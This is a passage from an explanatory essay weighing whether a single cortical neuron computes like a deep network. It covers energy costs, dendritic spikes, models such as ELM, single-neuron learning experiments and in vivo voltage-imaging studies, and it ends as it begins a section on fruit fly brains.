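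Cannell argues that slowness itself saves energy. By Cannell's estimate, a brain-like device would use about 10 watts at 1,000 cycles a second and about 10 kilowatts at a million. A brain with a fixed supply of energy can therefore have a very large, slow memory or a small, fast one, and Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is more useful to an animal that learns.

### Learning the same thing in many places

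The first layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, detects simple patterns such as edges. It has 96 filters with 363 weights each, or 34,848 in all. The network applies the same filters at 3,025 positions across the picture. If every position had its own copy, the layer would have about 105 million weights. Sharing the filters also speeds up learning, because an edge in the top left corner of a training picture improves the filter that the network uses at the bottom right.

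The visual cortex can't share weights in this way. The strength of a synapse depends on its physical state, such as how many receptors it has, and the spikes that axons carry don't copy that state to other synapses. Eye movements shift the same scene across different parts of the retina, which presumably helps each patch of cortex learn to detect edges, but every patch still needs its own synapses and its own means of adjusting them.

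Keeping each weight where the brain uses it saves energy. Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that a conventional chip stores weights in a separate memory and has to fetch them, whereas a synapse both stores a weight and applies it. Cannell estimates that sending only the neurons' outputs over long distances takes about 10,000 times less energy than moving all the weights would.

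A brain also can't copy what another brain has learned. Engineers can train an artificial network on one set of machines and run fixed copies of it on others, but every child has to learn to see and speak from experience. Each brain therefore needs the machinery for learning throughout its life. This helps to explain why brains have so many synapses and why each synapse is so complicated, but it doesn't explain why dendrites produce spikes.

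### Staying the same while every part changes

Most proteins in the brain last for days or weeks before the cell breaks them down and replaces them. If a protein has a half-life of ten days, only about one in 100 billion of the original molecules is left after a year. Yet people remember things for decades. Francis Crick pointed out this puzzle in 1984. A few proteins last much longer, but in general a synapse has to keep its strength while the cell replaces the molecules that produce it.

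*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) lists other upkeep that takes energy. Neurons remodel their connections and maintain the shape of their branches, while glia supply them with energy, clear away debris and respond to infection. Much of this is part of the half of the cortex's energy use that doesn't go to signalling.

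A neuron must also keep its activity within a useful range. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cortical neurons in a dish for two days and found that the cells strengthened their excitatory synapses. When the researchers made the neurons overactive instead, the synapses weakened. An artificial unit needs no such regulation after training, because its weights stay the same until somebody changes them.

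In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) found that neurons make a similar adjustment in living animals. They limited the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 15% less, and then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. Each mouse ate its fill shortly before the recording, so the results did not simply reflect hunger.

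In underfed mice, the currents through excitatory synapses were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, and reversing them took 29% less energy. The neurons still fired at the same average rate. Their electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level at which they fire.

Saving energy made the mice's vision less precise. Neurons that respond best to lines at a particular angle now responded to a range of angles 32% wider, and the mice found it harder to tell similar images apart. Their levels of leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, had fallen, and giving them extra leptin restored the precision. The experiment shows that some of a neuron's machinery controls how much energy the cell uses for accuracy. That machinery affects what the animal can see, but a computer with a steady power supply could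 do without it and always keep the higher precision.

### A small genome and a long history

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, as Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019. Naming one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list of 100 trillion synapses that names only the receiving neuron for each would therefore need

10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of chemical letters, each carrying two bits, or 6.2 × 10⁹ bits in total. That is nearly 600,000 times too little to list the brain's synapses, even if the genome described nothing else. By contrast, the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* holds around 200 million bits, and a list of the worm's roughly 7,000 synapses would take about 60,000.

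A human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a complete plan of one. Neurons carry out these rules themselves. A growing axon follows chemical signals through the tissue, recognises suitable partners by the molecules on their surfaces, and keeps or loses connections partly according to how active they are. An engineer can specify the connections of an artificial network, so its units need none of this equipment.

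The genome limit also gives some support to the view that each neuron is a powerful computer. The instructions for a complicated type of cell take up space in the genome only once, however many billions of copies the body makes, but a wiring diagram gets longer with every connection. If either more capable cells or more detailed wiring instructions could improve a brain, more capable cells might often have been easier to evolve.

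Evolution can also only change what already exists, and each change has to produce an animal that survives. Some ion channels and synaptic proteins have relatives in single-celled organisms, so neurons inherited part of their machinery from cells that existed before brains did. The starting point can matter a great deal. Squid axons, for example, have no myelin, and squid send urgent signals through giant axons about half a millimetre thick, which conduct at around 25 metres a second. A frog's axon with myelin can reach the same speed at a thickness of about 12 micrometres, with less than a thousandth of the cross-section.

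Brains can be well designed despite this history. In *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) describe brains as remarkably efficient and argue that evolution optimised their structure within limits set by geometry, biophysics and energy. Even a design close to the best that cells allow can be a poor one for silicon.

Byrnes takes a similar position. Byrnes mostly rejects the argument that AI will lag behind the brain for a long time because evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. Byrnes is also not very sympathetic to the argument that AI will become far more efficient than the brain because evolution is short-sighted and never aimed at skills such as programming, and guesses that leaving out irrelevant work such as smell would save perhaps a factor of two. Byrnes thinks the choice of hardware may matter more, because the same method of thinking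 might run much better on one kind of hardware than on another.

### Whether evolution would pay for useless complexity

Dettmers's argument that evolution should have removed any waste is also an objection to this view. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, a 2025 review, makes the same argument about the brain's constant background activity, which it links to planning and prediction. The argument also applies to the spikes that dendrites produce.

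In 2017, Moore, Ravassard and colleagues reported in *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* that dendritic spikes are very common. They implanted bundles of four fine electrodes in the brains of nine rats. Occasionally, a thin dendrite seemed to get trapped between the tips, and glia sealed the tips off from the surrounding tissue. The electrodes could then record the dendrite's voltage without piercing it, for up to four days, while the rat moved freely. The dendrites produced about five times as many spikes as the somas of pyramidal neurons during deep sleep, and about ten times as many while the rats explored.

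Lennie's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much energy this might take. Spreading a spike through a neuron's dendrites accounts for about 6% of the spike's total energy use. If the whole dendritic tree produced ten spikes for every one at the soma, they would add about 60% to the energy used by that spike. Spikes account for 13% of the cortex's energy use, so the extra energy would be around 8% of the total. Natural selection would be unlikely to preserve dendritic spikes that used this much energy without any benefit.

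Dendrites may not usually be so active, though. Moore and colleagues obtained only 25 such recordings from 194 electrode bundles, and they inferred that the signals came from dendrites without seeing the dendrites. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Balind, Lükő and colleagues, 2026) reports that most other studies of awake animals have found that dendrites are usually active together with the soma and that purely local activity is fairly rare. Balind, Lükő and colleagues saw the same overall pattern in the hippocampus of mice running through virtual corridors, although activity farther along the dendrites matched the soma less closely. They measured calcium, however, and Moore and colleagues warn that calcium measurements are too slow and indirect to track the brief sodium spikes that dendrites can produce. The two methods may therefore detect different events.

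Even if dendritic spikes are common and useful, they might be useful for reasons that apply only to cells. They could make up for the voltage a distant synapse's signal loses along a branch, reduce the number of signals a cell has to send, or trigger changes in a synapse's strength. Myelin, which speeds up signals along nerve fibers, is a clear example of a feature that matters only in cells. It takes a lot of energy to make, and people who lose it, as in multiple sclerosis, can have trouble moving, seeing and thinking. A computer doesn't need myelin because its wires are already fast.

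This reply can be too convenient, because almost any discovery about neurons could count as one more solution to a biological problem. It also assumes, sometimes wrongly, that chips don't have the same problem. Wu and colleagues cite figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two numbers on a chip and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, which is about 64,000 times as much. Moving data therefore takes a lot of energy in chips too, and branched units might save energy there for much the same reason as they may in the brain.

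## Whether a neuron that is hard to imitate does more work

Beniaguev and colleagues needed a deep network to reproduce the output of one simulated neuron, which shows that the neuron is hard to imitate. Several people have objected to the further conclusion that the neuron does as much useful computation as a deep network.

### What the size of an imitation measures

In 2021 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections to treating one neuron as equivalent to about 1,000 artificial units because of this result. The first is that nobody had run the test in reverse, to see how many neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Two systems can each need many of the other's parts to imitate them. Matching one cycle of a sine wave to within 1% of its peak takes about 20 straight lines joined end to end, while matching a zigzag made of two straight lines takes about 20 sine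 waves added together. Someone who ran only one of these tests could conclude that one shape was 20 times as complex as the other. Irving guessed that a reverse test could easily cut the figure of 1,000 by a factor of ten.

Irving's second objection is that a network may need fewer units per neuron when it imitates many neurons together. Suppose imitating one neuron takes 1,000 units, but 999 of them do preparatory work that other neurons can share. Then 1,000 neurons take 999 + 1,000 units, or about two each. Irving did not know how strong this effect would be in practice. It is probably much weaker than in this example, because neurons with different inputs can share less of the preparatory work. But a network that only had to do the same job as a group of neurons could also avoid reproducing the exact timing of each cell's spikes, which might reduce the number of units much further.

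Carlsmith similarly points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Like the transistor in Byrnes's comparison, a neuron could be hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with its function.

Unlike a hurricane, a neuron can be put to different uses. It has thousands of synapses, and changing their strengths changes which patterns make it fire, so at least some of its complexity is available for different jobs. But this flexibility is limited. At 4.7 bits per synapse, an estimate that Carlsmith cites, the strengths of 10,000 synapses hold 47,000 bits. Choosing one of 100 branches for each synapse would add about 66,000 more. The deep network had about 10 million weights, which hold 10 million bits even at one bit each. Experience can therefore give a neuron only a tiny fraction of the functions that training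 could give such a network.

The imitation result is still some evidence that each neuron is a powerful computer, since that would have been hard to believe if one artificial unit had matched the cell. But most things in biology are hard to simulate accurately, so people on both sides of the debate could have expected a single unit to fail.

### A much smaller imitation of the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the deep network was so large because its design was poorly suited to modelling the cell. The network keeps no running record of the cell's state, so it has to work the state out again from recent inputs every millisecond. A real neuron maintains its state in its voltage and in the concentrations of various molecules. The researchers built a model, the ELM neuron, that also maintains its state over time.

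In the ELM model, each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades with time. A small network with one hidden layer reads the traces, together with the current values of several "memory units", and proposes a change Δm to each memory unit. The unit then updates its value m:

m_next = k × m + λ × (1 − k) × Δm, where k = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time step, τ sets how long the memory lasts and λ scales the change. With one-millisecond steps and a τ of 25 milliseconds, k is 0.96, so a memory unit loses about 4% of its value each millisecond unless new input restores it. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

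The researchers used the same simulated cell, with 1,278 inputs, and the same standard of accuracy as the earlier study, an AUC of 0.991.

| Model | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Deep convolutional network | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM | 53,000 |
| ELM with branches | 8,000 |

The branched version first adds up neighbouring inputs, as if they were on the same stretch of dendrite, and passes only these sums to the small network. A version with 45 overlapping branches, 15 memory units and 5,329 weights also met the standard. That is about four times as many as a single artificial unit with 1,278 inputs would have. Using so few weights depends on knowing which inputs are neighbours, and the imitation got worse when the researchers ignored that information.

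The cell was the same in every case, so the thousandfold drop in weights came entirely from choosing a better model to imitate it. At two FLOPs per weight every millisecond, roughly the deep network's rate, the branched ELM model needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate for a whole brain of 10¹¹ neurons then falls from 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, slightly below the speed of the existing LineShine supercomputer.

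The cell was still more complex than a simple adder. Matching it accurately took between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the usual simplified neuron models have, and removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. Integrate-and-fire models also predicted the cell less well than an ELM model with only a few memory units. Spieler and colleagues caution that the model size needed depends on how close a fit is required, and that real neurons don't have to imitate other neurons.

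### How much computing a branching tree can add

The shape of dendrites may limit how much they can compute, an argument Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei. Many forms of dendritic processing amount to adding up the inputs on one part of the tree and applying a nonlinear function, such as an S-shaped curve, to the sum. Branches merge on their way to the soma, so a tree can't have more of these steps than it has inputs.

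Suppose that a point neuron has 1,000 inputs, that each addition takes one FLOP and that each nonlinear function takes ten. The neuron then needs

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

Dividing the same inputs among ten dendritic subunits, each with its own nonlinear function, gives

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The last two 10s cover summing the subunits' outputs and applying a final function at the soma. Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs. Even with a separate subunit for every input, the tree would add only 11,000 FLOPs, about 11 times the original total.

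The tree shape keeps the increase small only if both neurons handle all their inputs at every step. Carlsmith's main estimate for the brain is lower because it counts FLOPs for a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. A point neuron that also updates its soma every millisecond then needs 1 + 10 = 11 FLOPs per millisecond. If 100 subunits must also update every millisecond, at 11 FLOPs each, they add 1,100 FLOPs and make the total about 100 times as high.

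Even then, simulating the neuron takes only about 1.1 million FLOP/s, and simulating 10¹¹ of them takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is the top of Carlsmith's main range and far below the total from the deep network. A program might also be able to skip subunits that have received no new input.

Dendritic spikes that travel back into other branches complicate the argument, because signals then don't flow only towards the soma. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not. Some of the experts thought a handful of subunits would be enough. Carlsmith also lists a 2018 study by Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues, who simulated a pyramidal neuron in detail and gave it input like that in a living brain. A formula with one nonlinear step for the entire dendritic tree predicted the simulated cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy.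 Matching a voltage is easier than matching the timing of each spike, but the result suggests that a cell may not show its full complexity when it receives ordinary input.

### What one cell can learn to do

Giving a neuron a task is a more direct way to find out how much useful work it can do. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) did this with the layer 5 neuron model that later proved so hard to imitate. Idan Segev also worked on the imitation study.

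The simulated cell had 1,000 excitatory synapses and was shown random patterns, each of which activated 200 of them. It had to fire for half the patterns and stay silent for the rest. The perceptron rule, which was designed for simple artificial units, adjusted the synapses after each mistake. With 100 patterns, both the cell and an artificial unit that also had only excitatory inputs learned the task perfectly, but with 2,000, the artificial unit classified 77% correctly and the cell 70.5%.

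The cell did much worse when all its synapses were on the distant tuft, getting only 62% of 1,000 patterns right, while the artificial unit got them all right. A synapse can raise the local voltage only up to a fixed limit, and much of the signal fades on its way to the soma. Beyond a certain point, strengthening a distant synapse therefore has almost no effect on whether the cell fires.

So a cell that had taken millions of weights to imitate did slightly worse on this task than a single artificial unit. The training method may be part of the reason, because the perceptron rule doesn't move related inputs onto the same branch, where NMDA receptors could make them reinforce one another. A cell that could rearrange its synapses might do better.

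In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, Jones and Kording (2020) tested a simplified dendritic tree whose learning could make full use of its shape. Each branch point computes a weighted sum of two inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. The outputs are combined in pairs in the same way until one number reaches the soma. For pictures of 1,024 pixels, this takes ten levels and 2,047 weights. The model had to tell apart two classes of picture, such as handwritten 3s and 5s, and the researchers chose the pairs of classes that a linear classifier separated least accurately.

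They compared the tree with that linear classifier, which stands in for a point neuron, and with an ordinary network that had nearly the same number of weights as the tree but only two hidden units. They also connected 32 trees to one soma and gave every tree the same picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pictures | Linear classifier | One tree | Ordinary network, same size as one tree | 32 trees | Ordinary network, same size as 32 trees |
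|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87.5 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Clothing | 67.5 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Handwritten letters | 58.2 | 85.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Colour photographs | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |

One tree beat the linear classifier on all four kinds of picture but usually lost to a network with two hidden units and an output unit. The 32 trees roughly matched a network with 64 hidden units. That is strong performance for a single cell, but each input would have to contact the cell 32 times, and Jones and Kording cite a measurement of about four contacts between a pair of connected neurons.

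The linear classifier may also have been a weak baseline. The researchers divided the training pictures into ten sets, leaving roughly 1,000 digits per trial for a classifier with 1,024 inputs, and linear classifiers can do badly with so few examples. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) assigned one branched model neuron to each of the ten digits and took the most active neuron as the answer. Each neuron learned to respond most to its own digit, but a linear classifier was more accurate. This suggests that a linear classifier can be a strong baseline, though the comparison is rough because the two models had different numbers of weights.

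The ELM model did better on tasks that require memory. One task was to add two spoken digits, encoded as spikes. An ELM with 186,000 weights outperformed an LSTM with 956,000. Another task was to determine whether a path connected two dots in a 128-by-128-pixel picture, presented one pixel at a time. The ELM was right 77% of the time, while the two transformers in the comparison, the type of network behind language models, failed to learn the task. Larger networks designed for long sequences scored 88% and 98%.

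These versions of the model were much larger than the one that imitated the cell. For the picture task, the model had 150 memory units instead of 10 to 20. It also learned by working backwards through every earlier time step, which neurons probably can't do. Spieler and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about what a real neuron can learn.

### Whether branches save weights

If dendrites make a neuron more powerful, giving artificial units dendrites should let a network do the same work with fewer weights. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, built networks in which each dendrite sends its output only to its own soma. In most versions, each dendrite also receives only part of each image. They reported that these networks matched the best accuracy of ordinary networks on six image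 datasets with between a tenth and a thousandth of the weights.

The dendritic networks' saving disappeared when every dendrite received the whole image, which suggests that much of it came from limiting the inputs. Ordinary networks also improved when each unit received only part of the image, though the dendritic networks were still more efficient. Their advantage shrank further, but did not vanish, when they were compared with networks that had the same kind of limited input and randomly chosen sparse connections.

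Poirazi also worked on the 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, which found no such gain from branches in networks with equal numbers of weights. Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier advantages mainly to sparse connections and to less duplication between small units. They point out that Chavlis and Poirazi did not specifically separate the effect of sparse weights from that of dendrites. They also note that branches which share one output usually lose information that separate units would have passed on. If they are right, engineers could get most of the saving by removing connections from ordinary networks, without adding dendrites.

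Experiments by Safaai and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on factors such as population size. In small populations with few connections per unit, branched units classified colour photographs better than unbranched units with the same number of connections. With 64 units, the advantage was small or absent.

They also tested whether many stages of processing within one unit help, as the comparison with a deep network might suggest. They arranged 120 dendritic compartments in one, two, three or four levels, keeping the number of connections and weights the same. On clean pictures, extra levels did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron may therefore be a poor measure of how many stages are useful to it.

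The two studies seem to disagree about noise. Safaai and colleagues found that unbranched units were more accurate than branched ones when the noise was strong, whereas Chavlis and Poirazi found that dendritic networks performed better. This may be partly because they measured performance differently. Chavlis and Poirazi's efficiency scores include the number of weights and the length of training as well as accuracy, so a small network can score well without being more accurate.

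Some results are more favourable to dendrites. In one of Safaai and colleagues' larger tests, networks with branched units and sparse connections performed about as well as the fully connected layers they replaced, and were smaller once trained. But choosing which connections to keep can require a much larger set of candidate weights during training. In *Memory-DD*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used half as many weights as an LSTM to match it at predicting numerical values from sequences, although the "dendrites" in their model are simply multiplications between signals. They also note that dendritic models have been tested too little on large standard datasets.

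*Avoiding Catastrophe*, a study of networks that learn several tasks, makes the stronger claim that a network with dendrites and sparse activity is not equivalent to a larger ordinary one. In its experiments, a three-layer network of this kind far outperformed an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more weights. The paper's explanation is that training an ordinary network on one task disrupts what it has learned about another, and adding hidden units doesn't prevent this. The comparison shows that extra weights can't always replace a better arrangement. But since the successful network had both dendrites and sparse activity, it is hard to tell how much the dendrites contributed.

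### Teaching a living neuron to recognise digits

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing their idea that a layer 5 pyramidal neuron is equivalent to a seven-layer network by trying to teach a living one a task that such a network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith wrote that it would be very strong evidence if neurons could perform useful tasks thought to require very large networks. Carlsmith's adviser Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits.

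The experiment would be difficult because the researchers would have to turn each picture into a pattern of input at many chosen synapses, and change the strengths of those synapses when the cell's output was wrong. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, neuroscientists could not stimulate a neuron with arbitrary patterns of input.

Telling digits apart may also be too easy a task to settle the question. A linear classifier told 3s from 5s with 87.5% accuracy in Jones and Kording's tests, so a neuron could do fairly well just by adding up its inputs. A better test would use a task that no single artificial unit can do, such as firing when exactly one of two patterns is present. If a neuron succeeded, that would show that its dendrites do useful computation, and harder tasks of the same kind could then show how many artificial units it takes to match the cell.

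## How much a neuron's inner machinery matters in living brains

In brain slices and simulations, researchers choose which synapses to activate, so they can look for the patterns that best reveal what a dendrite can do. In a behaving animal, thousands of synapses receive signals that researchers don't control, and a dendrite that can act on its own may rarely do so.

### Telling a dendrite's own activity from an echo

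When a neuron fires, the spike also spreads from the soma back into the dendrites. A sudden voltage change in a dendrite may therefore be a local event that helped make the cell fire, or a spike arriving from the soma. Researchers can tell the two apart only by recording both places and seeing which changed first, and the delay is tiny. *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in the cortex of mice. The spike peaked about 1.5 milliseconds later in dendrites 50 micrometres from the soma than in the soma itself, and 4 milliseconds later at 280 micrometres.

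Most earlier studies of living animals tracked calcium, which enters a dendrite when its voltage rises. Calcium signals last about 100 times as long as the electrical events that cause them, so they can't show which part of the cell was active first. They can also make branches look more independent than they are. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A dendrite-resolved, in vivo transfer function from spike patterns to dendritic Ca2+*, recorded voltage and calcium together in 12 neurons from nine mice, all in CA2, a small area of the hippocampus. In one example, a burst of spikes raised the calcium in one branch but not in another, and the next burst did the reverse. The voltage in the two branches barely differed either time. Calcium channels are so sensitive to voltage that a slight difference can determine whether calcium enters.

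Voltage imaging avoids this problem. Researchers make a neuron produce a membrane protein whose brightness changes with the voltage, then film the cell at 500 to 1,000 frames a second. The review *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* explains that strong light gradually destroys the glow, which limits how long a recording can last, and that filming so fast limits the number of cells. In Wu and Lee's ten-minute recordings, the voltage signal faded to 71% of its original brightness. Such studies therefore tend to cover a few cells for a few minutes each.

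### Dendrites that lag behind the soma or lead it

The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons*, Noguchi, Terada and colleagues (2026) imaged voltage in the dendrites and cell bodies of place cells in area CA3 while mice explored virtual environments for drops of water.

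In familiar surroundings, the dendrites were generally active in the same places as the soma. After the researchers moved the reward, the soma soon adjusted, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern. Dendrites near the soma changed sooner than those farther away, according to *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026). When the researchers replaced the entire environment, some distant dendrites instead took up a new pattern first, and the soma adopted it only after the mouse had explored repeatedly.

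While the mice rested after the task, dendrites that had been active in the same places tended to stay coordinated during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of hippocampal activity that many researchers link to memory.

Halilovic, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, who was not involved in the research, as saying that "a neuron itself is already a neural network". The recordings support only the narrower conclusion that parts of one cell can carry different signals at the same time, which a point neuron cannot reproduce. But the voltage in a branch depends on the synapses there, so even a passive branch would have its own voltage pattern if its inputs differed from those elsewhere on the cell. Evidence that a branch computes would have to show that it combines its inputs in a way that a simple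 sum could not.

Gabrielle Girardeau, another neuroscientist outside the study, described a related problem to Mesa. CA3 neurons are densely connected to one another, so some of what looks like computing in a dendrite could come from the surrounding network. If a neuron's neighbours have already learned a new environment, their spikes could make its dendrites show the new pattern before its soma starts to fire in the right place. Recording the inputs to each branch along with its voltage could help to show whether this is happening. Attila Losonczy, who led the study, told Mesa that the team is still looking for the mechanism that connects groups of synapses to the soma and disconnects them.

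### Dendrites that follow the soma

Adam Cohen's laboratory at Harvard got a very different result in CA1, a neighbouring area of the hippocampus. The researchers implanted tiny prisms in the brains of mice to see neurons from their lowest dendrites to their highest, and recorded voltages while the mice navigated a virtual environment. Although the dendrites branch in a complicated way, two or three electrical compartments accounted for most of the activity: the lower dendrites, the soma and the upper dendrites. Within a compartment, the voltages in different branches mostly rose and fell together.

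Spikes travelling back from the soma triggered almost all the fast spikes in the dendrites. The researchers concluded that dendritic spikes are mainly a consequence of the cell's firing and seldom its cause. The dendrites still influenced the cell's output, because the returning spikes sometimes set off a longer rise in voltage in the upper dendrites, which made the soma fire a burst. But the researchers suggested that these dendritic responses mainly serve to change synapses.

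The same laboratory found a similar pattern in two other brain areas. In CA2, Wu and colleagues saw 57 events confined to a dendrite in two hours of recording, all in four of the 12 cells. Calcium events at the soma were 23 times as frequent. In the cortex, Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded from nine neurons in nine mice. When the mice were awake, each neuron's dendrites had about three brief local events a minute, compared with 77 spikes a minute that spread back into them from the soma. The local events never came just before a spike at the soma, so they did not seem to help the cell fire.

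However, the cortical dendrites did not behave as a single unit. In awake mice, the voltages of branches more than 300 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.50. Recording noise would have kept the correlation below about 0.85 even if the voltages had been identical, but the branches still had a lot of activity they did not share. Under anaesthesia, the correlation was 0.73.

Wong-Campos and colleagues also used light to excite individual branches, and the voltage change stayed mostly in the targeted branch. They infer that branches usually act together because they receive similar inputs, rather than because the cell's electrical properties force them to. If so, branches could act independently when they receive different inputs.

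### Why the results differ

| Area and study | What the researchers recorded | What the mice were doing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA3, Noguchi and colleagues | Voltage | Looking for water as the reward or surroundings changed | Some dendrites lagged behind the soma or led it |
| CA1, Cohen's laboratory | Voltage | Navigating a virtual environment | Two or three compartments explained most activity |
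| CA2, Wu and colleagues | Voltage and calcium | Walking along a virtual track | Purely local events were rare |
| Cortex, Wong-Campos and colleagues | Voltage | Quietly awake or anaesthetised | Branches shared much of their activity |
| CA3, Balind and colleagues | Calcium | Looking for water in virtual corridors | Distant dendrites matched the soma less closely |

The brain region studied may explain some of the difference. Balind and colleagues note that the upper dendrites of CA3 neurons branch early, which could let the subtrees work fairly independently. But in recordings from 34 CA3 neurons in 15 mice, they rarely saw activity confined to one short stretch of dendrite. Moore, Rashid and colleagues (2023) also measured calcium and found, in *Sub-cellular population imaging tools reveal stable apical dendrites in hippocampal area CA3*, that dendrites responded to the mouse's location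 much as the soma did.

Results also differ within CA1. Another team studied this area with a method like the one used in CA3, voltage imaging that corrects for the animal's movements during recording. They reported that isolated dendritic events were common. Brain area therefore can't fully explain why results differ.

Each method can produce errors. Light that scatters between branches can make them look more alike, although Wong-Campos and colleagues estimated that stray light made up only about 9% of their dendrite signals. Their equipment also detected local events that they triggered deliberately. Noise and small movements can make a thin dendrite seem independent when it is not. A direct test would use both methods on the same kind of neuron during the same task.

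The task is probably at least as important. Even in CA3, the dendrites generally matched the soma until the researchers changed the reward or the environment. Most of the other recordings in the table come from calmer conditions, in which dendrites may be less likely to differ from the soma. The CA3 and CA1 studies also differed in emphasis, with one comparing where on the track each part of the cell was active and the other tracing where fast spikes began. Both results could be correct, because a dendrite could keep its own pattern in slower voltage changes even if nearly all its fast spikes came from the soma. Losonczy's team is now testing a hippocampal area with different inputs, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Individual Brain Cells Store Long-Term Memories Utilizing Independent Dendrites* (2026).

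Balind and colleagues recorded 75 fast events that seemed to begin in distant dendrites, and about half also appeared at the soma. The cell was often more active afterwards, especially in the first 20 seconds, but the increase was not tied to any particular place. The event might have made the cell more excitable, or stronger input might have caused both the event and the later activity.

Balind and colleagues also tested whether dendritic events serve to change synapses. Large, slow calcium events that spread through the whole cell are a leading candidate, because earlier work had shown that they can make a neuron start responding to a new place. In CA3, only three of 63 such events did so. The researchers suspect that a second signal may be needed, such as a chemical that adjusts many cells at once. They caution that they could have missed weak changes and that a virtual corridor gives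 the hippocampus less to respond to than a real one. If the figure is roughly right, most of these events neither make the cell respond to a new place nor immediately change how it fires.

### How well one sum predicts a cell under lifelike input

In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, the study Carlsmith cites, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) adjusted the input to their simulated cortical neuron until its dendrites behaved like those recorded in living mice. The simulated neuron had more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, and inputs that were active together were often on the same stretch of dendrite.

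They first showed that simple tests can exaggerate how much the strength of NMDA receptors matters. When they activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, as experimenters do in brain slices, the combined response was smaller than the sum of the separate responses if the receptors were weak, and larger if they were strong. But under lifelike input, the same versions of the cell produced almost identical voltages, apart from a small constant offset.

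The researchers then tried to predict the voltage at the soma with a formula of this kind:

V(t) = g(Σ wⱼxⱼ(t))

Here xⱼ(t) is the fading trace left by recent spikes at synapse j, wⱼ is the weight of that synapse, and g is one S-shaped function for the whole cell. This formula is very close to that of an artificial unit, except that each input's effect lasts for a while. The formula explained about 90% of the variation in the voltage. Dividing the dendrites into 23 subunits arranged in six layers, each with its own function, raised the figure only to 91.5%.

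The single sum also did well for other cells. A sum without g explained 95% of the voltage in a simulated cerebellar granule cell. For a CA1 pyramidal neuron, one sum followed by g explained more than 90%, and five subunits in two layers explained over 95%. The single sum therefore missed less than 10% of the CA1 cell's voltage, and local processing accounted for a substantial part of that.

The dendrites' special channels still mattered. When the researchers removed them, each excitatory input had a smaller and shorter effect, so the formula needed very different settings. Much of the machinery thus seemed to change how strongly and how long an input counts, which an artificial unit can imitate by changing its weights and letting its inputs fade more slowly. Sending every input through both a fast path and a slow path, each with its own S-shaped function, helped more than adding subunits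 did. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study, also found that a single dendritic tree can process its inputs in parallel, which a purely branch-by-branch description leaves out.

A prediction that explains 90% of the voltage may still miss many spikes. Ujfalussy and colleagues stopped the simulated cell from firing to study its underlying voltage, and the extra subunits helped most in predicting large rises, which are the ones likely to trigger spikes. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a deep network to predict the exact millisecond of each spike. How much detail a model of the neuron needs depends on whether the rest of the brain relies on such exact timing.

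### Fly brains built from simple units

The fruit fly allows a different test, because researchers have mapped nearly every neuron and synapse in its brain. In a simulation, they can replace each neuron with a simple unit, keep the wiring and see whether the circuit still works.

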